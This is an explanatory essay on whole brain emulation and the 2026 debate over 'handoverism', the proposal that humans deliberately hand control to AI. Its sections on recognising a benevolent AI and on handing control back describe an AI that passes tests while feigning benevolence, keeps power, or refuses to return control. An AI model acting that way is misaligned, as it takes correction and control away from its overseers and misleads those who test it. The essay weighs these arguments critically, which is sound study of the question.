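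The first emulations probably couldn't match AI in speed or cost. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that each one would need about 20,000 of today's common data-centre GPUs, cost $40,000 an hour and run at most about five times as fast as a human. An hour of an emulation's work would cost roughly 750 times as much as an hour of an OpenAI agent's work did in October. If the price of an emulation halved every two years, a copy running at human speed would take about 15 years to become as cheap as a professional who costs $200 an hour.

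The copy might also be inaccurate. The same post compares slightly wrong learning rules to long-term drug use, which can leave someone recognizable but with different moods and judgement. Even a perfect copy would have the original's faults. Cortés and Pizarro had human values, but this did little to help the people they conquered.

Editing could then change the values that made an emulation an ally. Suppose an emulated engineer edits out its boredom, then its loneliness, then any wish to spend time with slow biological friends. Each change is small, and each version approves of the next. The last version may still remember the engineer's childhood but no longer care about anyone in it. In *Embracing competitive developments*, Koene (2011) argues for emulation in a world of constant competition, but expects some minds to learn to modify their own reward mechanisms, as humans have already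 begun to do.

Speed could separate emulations from people even without editing. To an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, a ten-second wait for a person's reply would feel like nearly three hours. Employers could also select emulations without editing them, by copying those that already cared least about anything but work. Shulman suggests choosing, testing and educating the first emulations carefully, so that the groups they form stay closer to human values. This could help if the people in charge had good judgement and enough of a lead to resist competition.

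Emulations would be more human by descent than any AI system. But if copies of 1,000 people ran the world, the other eight billion would have no more say than they would under AI. Those people would do well only if the emulations wanted to look after them. A mind that began as a person is more likely to want this, but every round of editing and selection makes it less certain. The emulations' success would reasonably count as human success if they still cared about the people they came from, but much less so if they had kept only the memories.

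### Whether the person survives

Biological humans would need allies less if they could become emulations themselves. Chalmers preferred this to living as an inferior beside superintelligence, and in *Mind Uploading* (2014) he defends a gradual method. He imagines a man called Dave who has 1 percent of his brain replaced each month by circuits that work exactly as the old cells did. After one month he still seems to be Dave, and no later month seems to make him someone else. If he is the same person after each step, the fully electronic Dave at the end of 100 months is the original Dave. Anyone who denies this would have to say that replacing some tiny part of the brain, perhaps a single neuron, can kill a person.

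Chalmers similarly argues that Dave would stay conscious. Otherwise his consciousness would have to vanish suddenly when one small part was replaced, or fade while he kept insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both implausible, though someone who thinks only living tissue can be conscious might accept the second.

The main reason to doubt that a person would survive being uploaded comes from copying. Suppose a machine scans Dave without harming him and starts an emulation. The biological Dave has a better claim to Dave's house and friends than the emulation does, apparently because he is Dave. If so, the emulation is someone else. Destroying the biological Dave wouldn't seem to change that, so a scan that destroys the brain seems to kill the person and then create a digital twin.

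An optimist can reply that Dave splits in two and survives as both, while a pessimist can answer the gradual argument by saying that survival comes in degrees, so Dave slowly dies over the 100 months. Chalmers leans toward optimism but would hesitate before a destructive upload. He would happily choose a gradual upload over life in an increasingly slow biological body. But every method that can now map a whole brain's synapses destroys the brain, and nobody has built devices that could replace neurons one by one.

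Even a successful gradual upload wouldn't guarantee that a person's values survived later editing. Chalmers's argument that a person can survive gradual uploading assumes that the new parts work exactly like the old ones, and edited parts don't. He thinks a person could also survive gradual enhancement, but a person can survive while their values change, as people do when they abandon the beliefs of their youth over several decades.

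### If AI arrives first

AI will probably surpass people before emulation is possible. Schons expects human emulation in the late 2040s, while Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. AI could then speed up emulation, but chemistry and living tissue would still limit the pace. Neurons grown for experiments take one to three months to mature, and scanning a human brain within a year would require around 16,000 microscopes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* therefore estimates a delay of at least about a year, even with help from superintelligence.

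During that year, whoever controlled the most capable AI, or the AI itself, could decide whose brains to scan, what to change in them and how many copies to run. Emulations would be more useful as allies if governments halted AI progress until emulations were ready. The ten-year delay in *AI 2040* might be long enough if AI did much of the research, but by Schons's dates it would end several years too early. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives about a 1 percent chance that emulations would be useful and the world would agree to such a halt. Without a halt, people would get emulation only if the AI systems or their owners chose to provide it.

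## Handing over control by choice: the case for and against

People could also deliberately let AI systems rule because they expect the systems to do it better. In the autumn of 2026 this idea, known as handoverism, spread from the AI safety community into newspapers and company statements. The debate is hard to follow because people often treat three separate claims as one. Some think AI rule is unavoidable, others think it would be good for humans, and a few think it would be good in itself, even if no humans were left.

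Parekh (2026), in *AI*, credits the essayist Scott Alexander with separating the last two. Alexander uses "successionism" for the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of Earth, even at humans' expense. He says almost everyone in AI safety opposes it. Handoverists put human interests first but think aligned AI in positions of control may serve them best.

In *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), Kokotajlo distinguishes letting AI systems make decisions from trusting systems that could do great harm. A full handover involves both, so letting AI do a job doesn't by itself amount to one. A company that lets AI set its prices but can switch it off has handed over decisions while placing little trust in the AI. A government that relies on AI that could overthrow it is trusting that AI heavily, even if it still signs every order itself.

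### Whether AI rule is unavoidable

*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) begins with a man who builds AI at a large company. He told Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, that he didn't want AI to rule but saw no other option after superintelligence, which he thought nobody could now stop. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this attitude the industry's "silent consensus" and wants people to reject it. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he told a Harvard audience (The Harvard Crimson, 2026). OpenAI published an adapted version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), as Ball's personal view.

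The argument for handing over control is that competition will produce superintelligence whatever any one company does, and that people who then insist on making their own decisions will lose to those who let AI make them. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon, quoted in *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026), supports the second claim by observing that the organizations that gave more of themselves to AI have been the ones to succeed.

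The first step, that AI rule is inevitable, is weaker than it sounds. Suppose five companies would each stop if the other four did, but each expects the others to continue. None of them stops, and each takes the others' behaviour as proof that stopping is impossible. Teslo has said that some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they can't stop by themselves. Anyone who hopes for this must think an outside force could succeed, so "inevitable" means only that no company can prevent the outcome alone. Even if AI rule were certain, it could still be bad.

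### Government as a service

Alexander's essay *Against Against Handover* (October 2026) treats government as a service that people might one day automate like any other. He compares five forms of AI rule, which he calls Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. "Kemalist AI" presumably alludes to Turkey's army, which several times removed governments in the name of Kemal Atatürk's principles and later returned power to civilians. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud and leaves everything else to them.

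In the God version, people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned and ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Parekh and Teslo both take this to be the version Alexander likes best. If the AI is fully aligned, overruling it would make things worse by people's own standards, so it follows almost by definition that they should hand over control. The disagreement is over whether anyone could build such an AI and recognize it, and whether people want anything from government besides good results.

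Supporters of AI rule often compare it with self-driving cars, as Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If automated cars prevented 80 percent of those deaths, insisting on human drivers would lead to 32,000 avoidable deaths a year. But a passenger in an automated car still chooses the destination, and much of politics is about choosing goals. An AI system could work out how each pension age would affect workers and retirees, but people disagree about how much each group should give up for the other. In the God version, the AI would decide that tradeoff too.

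People can also cancel a service they dislike. Voters can similarly remove a government at an election, but nobody could end a godlike AI's control without its consent.

### Rulers that reflect on ethics

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) makes a more detailed case. The pseudonymous author wrote it while visiting Forethought, an organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. The author argues that AI could surpass people in virtue because developers can aim to make it kind, whereas people evolved without anyone aiming for that. AI could also be far more intelligent, and fast enough to deal with dangers that leave no time for parliamentary debate.

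Bentham's Bulldog wants the AI systems in charge to study ethics and change their values when they find good reasons to, even if they end up disagreeing with most people. He doesn't want them to enforce today's moral beliefs. If European rulers had been able to make their morality permanent in 1700, slavery might still be legal.

One reason is that plausible moral theories can disagree enormously about the best future. Under totalism, a population's value is its total welfare. Under critical-level theories, an extra life is an improvement only if its welfare is above some level. Suppose that level is 5, and compare two futures.

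| Future | Value under totalism | Value with a critical level of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A trillion minds, each with welfare 1 | 1 trillion | −4 trillion |
| A billion minds, each with welfare 10 | 10 billion | 5 billion |

A totalist thinks the second future is only 1 percent as good as the first. On the other theory, the first future is far worse than having no minds at all. Someone who uses the wrong theory to choose between the two futures therefore loses nearly everything that matters under the right one.

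Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on a compromise among reasonable moral theories would have less than 10 percent of the value of one run on the correct theory, and that a world run on no moral theory would have less than 10 percent of the compromise's value. Reflective AI would probably bring about the best of these worlds if there are moral truths to find, and the compromise if there aren't. People left in control would probably bring about the worst, because few of them spend much time working out how to do the most good.

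The argument depends mostly on these guesses. If the best world is worth 100 and the unsteered one is worth 1, a handover with a 2 percent chance of the best world and a 98 percent chance of a worthless one has an expected value of 2, so it looks better than human control. The fact that the guesses can justify such a gamble is a reason to doubt them.

Bentham's Bulldog doesn't recommend gambling like this, and argues that before a handover people should have strong evidence that the AI isn't scheming, is good at philosophy and is willing to revise its values. The AI should also have stable preferences, far greater intelligence than humans, and a record of good decisions when less was at stake, for instance in running a company. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that current models lack stable preferences.

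According to the essay, people would also reject some correct answers. For example, they probably wouldn't create the best world if it turned out to contain a huge number of lives barely worth living. Bentham's Bulldog treats this as a reason to take the decision away from them, which changes the argument from one about what is good for humans to one about what is good in itself.

The essay suggests a compromise in which human values govern nearby space and AI pursues the greatest good farther away. The AI would give up very little, since a thousand stars are about a hundred-millionth of the Milky Way. But people would need some assurance that the AI would keep to the deal, which raises the commitment problem again.

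### Consent and self-government

Teslo asks what part the consent of most of humanity would play in a handover, and what democracy could mean under a godlike AI. Bentham's Bulldog replies that representative democracy is already a kind of handoff, and that every generation eventually leaves its affairs to the next. But voters can dismiss their representatives, and parents raise the generation that replaces them. People who had handed final authority to an AI would have neither kind of influence unless the AI allowed it.

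Another reply is that a political system is only as good as its decisions. On that view, giving people a say has no value of its own, and it matters very little beside the interests of digital minds that may one day outnumber humans by billions to one. But in many countries, the law lets a competent adult refuse an operation that would save their life, even if the doctor is plainly right about the risks. People can value authority over their own lives enough to accept worse results. The medical example supports leaving private choices to individuals more clearly than it supports keeping humans in charge of decisions about pandemics or weapons, where one person's mistake can kill others.

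The essay also suggests that AI could take over through ordinary politics if artificial minds got the vote and kept multiplying. Denying them the vote would wrong them if they have interests that matter. But before giving them the vote, a country would have to solve the problem of mass-produced voters and persuade its current voters to agree.

Even a majority vote for AI rule would settle the matter only for those who voted. In November 1852, about 97 percent of French voters approved an empire under Napoleon III, though his government had suppressed much of the opposition. France became a republic again in 1870, after the Prussians captured him in battle. People probably could not capture a superintelligence, so later generations might be unable to reverse a vote for AI rule.

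Jack Despain Zhou, who writes as Tracing Woodgrains, has a deeper objection. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026), he states that he does not consent and argues that there is no single human will for an AI to follow. Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a superintelligence should carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want together if they knew more and thought longer. Zhou replies that no person or society has such a volition, because each is a coalition of competing wishes. He argues that any permanent settlement would create permanent losers, who would be right to reject it.

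Defenders of handing over control can propose a moral parliament. If reflection would lead 50 percent of all people to totalism, 30 percent to one rival theory and 20 percent to another, the AI could give each theory a matching share of the votes. But someone still has to decide what counts as good reflection and who belongs to the population, and those choices can change the shares.

Every government has this problem, and existing ones also rule people who never agreed to them. But people who lose an election can try again. Zhou's argument therefore counts against any absolute, permanent ruler, including a human dictator with obedient machines. Someone who thinks such a dictator is the likely alternative might still choose the AI.

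### Whether anyone could recognize a benevolent AI

Teslo also doubts that people could ever establish that an AI was benevolent. Suppose they think there is a 10 percent chance that a system is pretending to be benevolent. If a benevolent system always passes a certain test and a pretender passes half the time, one pass lowers the chance of pretence to about 5 percent. Ten independent passes lower it to about 1 in 9,000. But if a pretender can tell when people are testing it and always behaves well during tests, the chance stays at 10 percent however many tests the system passes.

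Some of the evidence that an AI can be trusted with control has to come from inside the system. Bentham's Bulldog would accept either very strong interpretability research, which tries to read a model's motives from its internal workings, or consistent good behaviour in important situations where the AI could have misbehaved. Interpretability could catch an AI that behaves perfectly but is only pretending to have good motives, though researchers can't yet read a large model's motives reliably. Good behaviour is weaker evidence, because no trial can reproduce the situation that matters most, in which nobody can take the power back. An AI that wanted to keep power would have good reason to behave honestly in earlier trials, such as running a company.

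Alexander's side can fairly answer that voters choose presidents on much weaker evidence. People can't read a candidate's mind either, and some candidates lie for years. But a president needs officials and soldiers who may refuse orders, usually has to leave office after a few years, and eventually dies. A permanent ruler without these limits would have to meet a much higher standard of proof.

### Handing control back

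The standard could be lower if people could reverse the handover. They might put AI in charge only until the most dangerous period had passed, after which the AI could return control. During that period, AI systems that shared human values might even slow progress when human leaders had failed to, because they could be better at negotiating agreements.

The Roman Republic also handed over control by choice, appointing a dictator in emergencies for up to six months. For about three centuries dictators gave the power back, often early. In 82 BCE the general Sulla revived the office without a time limit, and in 44 BCE Julius Caesar became dictator for life. Earlier dictators had commanded citizens who expected to go home, whereas Sulla and Caesar had armies loyal to them personally. Rome could rely on dictators to give power back only while they depended on other Romans.

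A benevolent AI might also refuse to return control out of concern for people, for example if it believed they would start a disastrous war once back in charge. People who wanted a temporary handover would therefore need a system that gives back power even when it expects them to use it badly.

They would also need to know how to govern. Officials who only reviewed what AI had written could get out of practice, as the Polish colonoscopists may have done. If careers last 30 years, ages are evenly spread and nobody new learns the work, half of the people who know how to do it will have retired after 15 years. If AI governed well, this loss of skill would stay hidden because nothing would go wrong to reveal it.

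Practice can slow this down. In 2013 the American aviation regulator urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of autopilots could weaken their ability to recover from trouble. Governments could likewise leave some real decisions to people and accept somewhat worse results. As the AI improved, those results would fall further short of what it could achieve, and the practice would become harder to defend to voters.

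### Whether humanity should make way for something better

The most radical argument would apply even if AI did nothing for people. In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), the philosopher Derek Shiller argues that if people can give later generations a much better world with fairly little sacrifice, they have a strong moral reason to do it. People may one day be able to create artificial beings with whatever traits they choose, and those beings could have happier lives than humans can. Shiller concludes that people should then engineer their own extinction, so that the Earth's resources can support those beings instead.

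Others appeal to destiny. Ginevra Davis's essay *The Silicon Man*, which Teslo quotes, suggests that humanity's purpose may be to create its successors, and compares humans to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer's main software. In October 2026 Elon Musk said that superintelligence spreading to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". The comparison proves little, because one thing can make another possible without that being its purpose, as grass did for cattle.

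Shiller's argument is more serious, but the harm to people may not be small. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler imagines that everyone becomes infertile and humanity dies out with the people now alive. Nobody would die early, yet Scheffler expects that much of what people do, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would seem pointless to them. Shiller could reply that artificial successors would carry on human projects. That might be enough for people who saw the successors as their children, as Moravec did, but probably not for most parents.

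Replacement also has little advantage over sharing. In the bargain that Shulman and Bostrom describe, humans keep 0.01 percent of all resources. If value is proportional to resources, replacing them would make the future at most about 0.01 percent better. Shiller's case is stronger if everyone is confined to one crowded planet, but the technology needed to replace humanity might also make it possible to settle space.

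The successors might also feel nothing. Many philosophers think that consciousness depends on what a system does, so the right program would be conscious on any hardware. Chalmers's argument about Dave's gradual replacement supports this view. According to integrated information theory, a rival theory, consciousness depends on the physical structure of the hardware, and an ordinary digital computer would have almost none, whatever program it ran. In 2023 Chalmers put the chance that that year's language models were conscious below 10 percent, and suggested 25 percent or more for the systems that might follow within a decade. What an AI system says about its feelings is poor evidence, because it learned to talk about feelings from human writing and its developers trained it further on how to answer.

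Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that artificial successors would be conscious, and that conscious successors would have 100 times as much well-being as the humans they replaced. On average, replacement would then produce 20 times as much well-being as keeping humans, but with an 80 percent chance that nobody would be left to enjoy anything. Sharing the world with them would give up almost none of that average and would leave somebody to enjoy the world in either case. Some philosophers think knowledge and achievement have value even without experience, so for them an unconscious civilization might not be entirely worthless, but that would be a strange reason for humans to accept being replaced.

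Uncertainty about whether AI systems are conscious also weakens the case for permanent human control. If they have feelings, having them work for people forever without rights could be a terrible injustice. People could reduce that risk by giving AI systems some legal protection without giving them final authority.

### Mowshowitz's dilemma

Mowshowitz dislikes handover, but he thinks every alternative he has looked at is either worse or so unstable that it would collapse. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligent AI. He says most companies know that people don't want a handover, but they have no other solution and hope to work one out later with help from wiser AI.

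Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, has suggested a more definite plan, in which AI monitors would help people stay in control and well-behaved systems would stay far enough ahead to keep badly behaved ones from being able to endanger the world. But a lead only delays the danger, so either defences must improve as quickly as the badly behaved systems do or progress must slow down. Barak accepts that the plan needs a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

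Mowshowitz bases his conclusion on existing proposals, so a better proposal could still refute it. A ban on superintelligence would also be unstable, because any country that cheated could gain a great deal. It might still be easier to enforce than a rule that AI must obey people. Inspectors can find a giant data centre, but it is much harder to tell whether an official who approves everything an AI recommends is really in charge. *AI 2040* combines a delay with a later handover, which only postpones the dilemma.

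### What companies and governments say

Citing people familiar with internal discussions, Mills reported in November 2026 a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei wants AI to remain subject to democratic processes and distinguishes AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as designing a cancer drug. He would slow or stop automation in some cases, including when AI helps develop its successors without enough human supervision.

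BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to 'surrender' to AI* (2026) points out that Dario Amodei's denial didn't address his earlier remarks. In February he had said that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in cases where lives are at stake, and in 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research and give orders to humans. These remarks are compatible with his denial because they concern particular kinds of work. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is harder to reconcile with it. The essay mentions a possible economy in which AI systems decide what to reward in humans and distribute resources accordingly, and deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But he offered this as one possibility, and he has also said that people will often want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

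Observers disagree about whether to believe him. Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with everything else Amodei has said publicly. The closest thing to a contradiction he found was a 2023 company slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box", which he doubts the company fully approved. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, infers Amodei's support for handover from his writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that racing to replace people with machines is already undemocratic because nobody voted for it; that criticism also applies to Anthropic's rivals.

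OpenAI officially opposes handing over control. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, goes further than most company statements by calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, has also rejected one. Amodei accuses unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing what they build. His criticism is partly fair, since OpenAI's agents are taking over its research too, but a company can consistently support limits on everyone while refusing to slow down alone.

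Governments are divided. On November 30 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement that would also cover independent checks and the disclosure of risks. Burnham has indicated that a British AI law should wait for international principles, so his proposal has no legal force for now. President Donald Trump has rejected a slowdown because he wants the United States to stay ahead of China, according to *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026).

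### What the public and the field think

Americans mostly don't want AI to rule, even if it rules well. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) presents a Blue Rose Research survey that asked just over 2,000 adults about the futures that AI companies describe as success. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

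| Pollster | View | Share of American adults |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | It is very or extremely important that government keep AI under human control | About 80% |
| AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| Blue Rose | Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Blue Rose | Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| Blue Rose | View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Blue Rose | Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
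| Blue Rose | Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |

In a poll of 2,000 people, chance can move a result by about two points either way, but wording can move it much more. Hendrix found that across five polls in 2026, 55 to 77 percent of respondents said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys with different questions and found more negative than positive views in every one. In a Pew survey that offered a middle answer, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose the middle answer.

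These polls cover only Americans, and people may change their minds when they see results. In 1969 most Americans told pollsters that test-tube babies were against God's will, but within months of the first birth in 1978 a majority approved of IVF. But couples could try IVF without involving anyone else, while people who wanted to try being ruled by a superintelligence would have to put their neighbours under its rule too.

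Support inside the field is much harder to measure. The most widely repeated figure is Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of handoverism, and that the share is higher among people in core roles at the companies. She had been in San Francisco for three weeks and based the estimate on conversations, not a random-sample survey. Parekh describes it as including both people who welcome AI rule and people who are merely resigned to it. Williams nevertheless cites it as the share who support handover, which counts the man at the start of Teslo's essay as a supporter even though he told her he didn't want handover.
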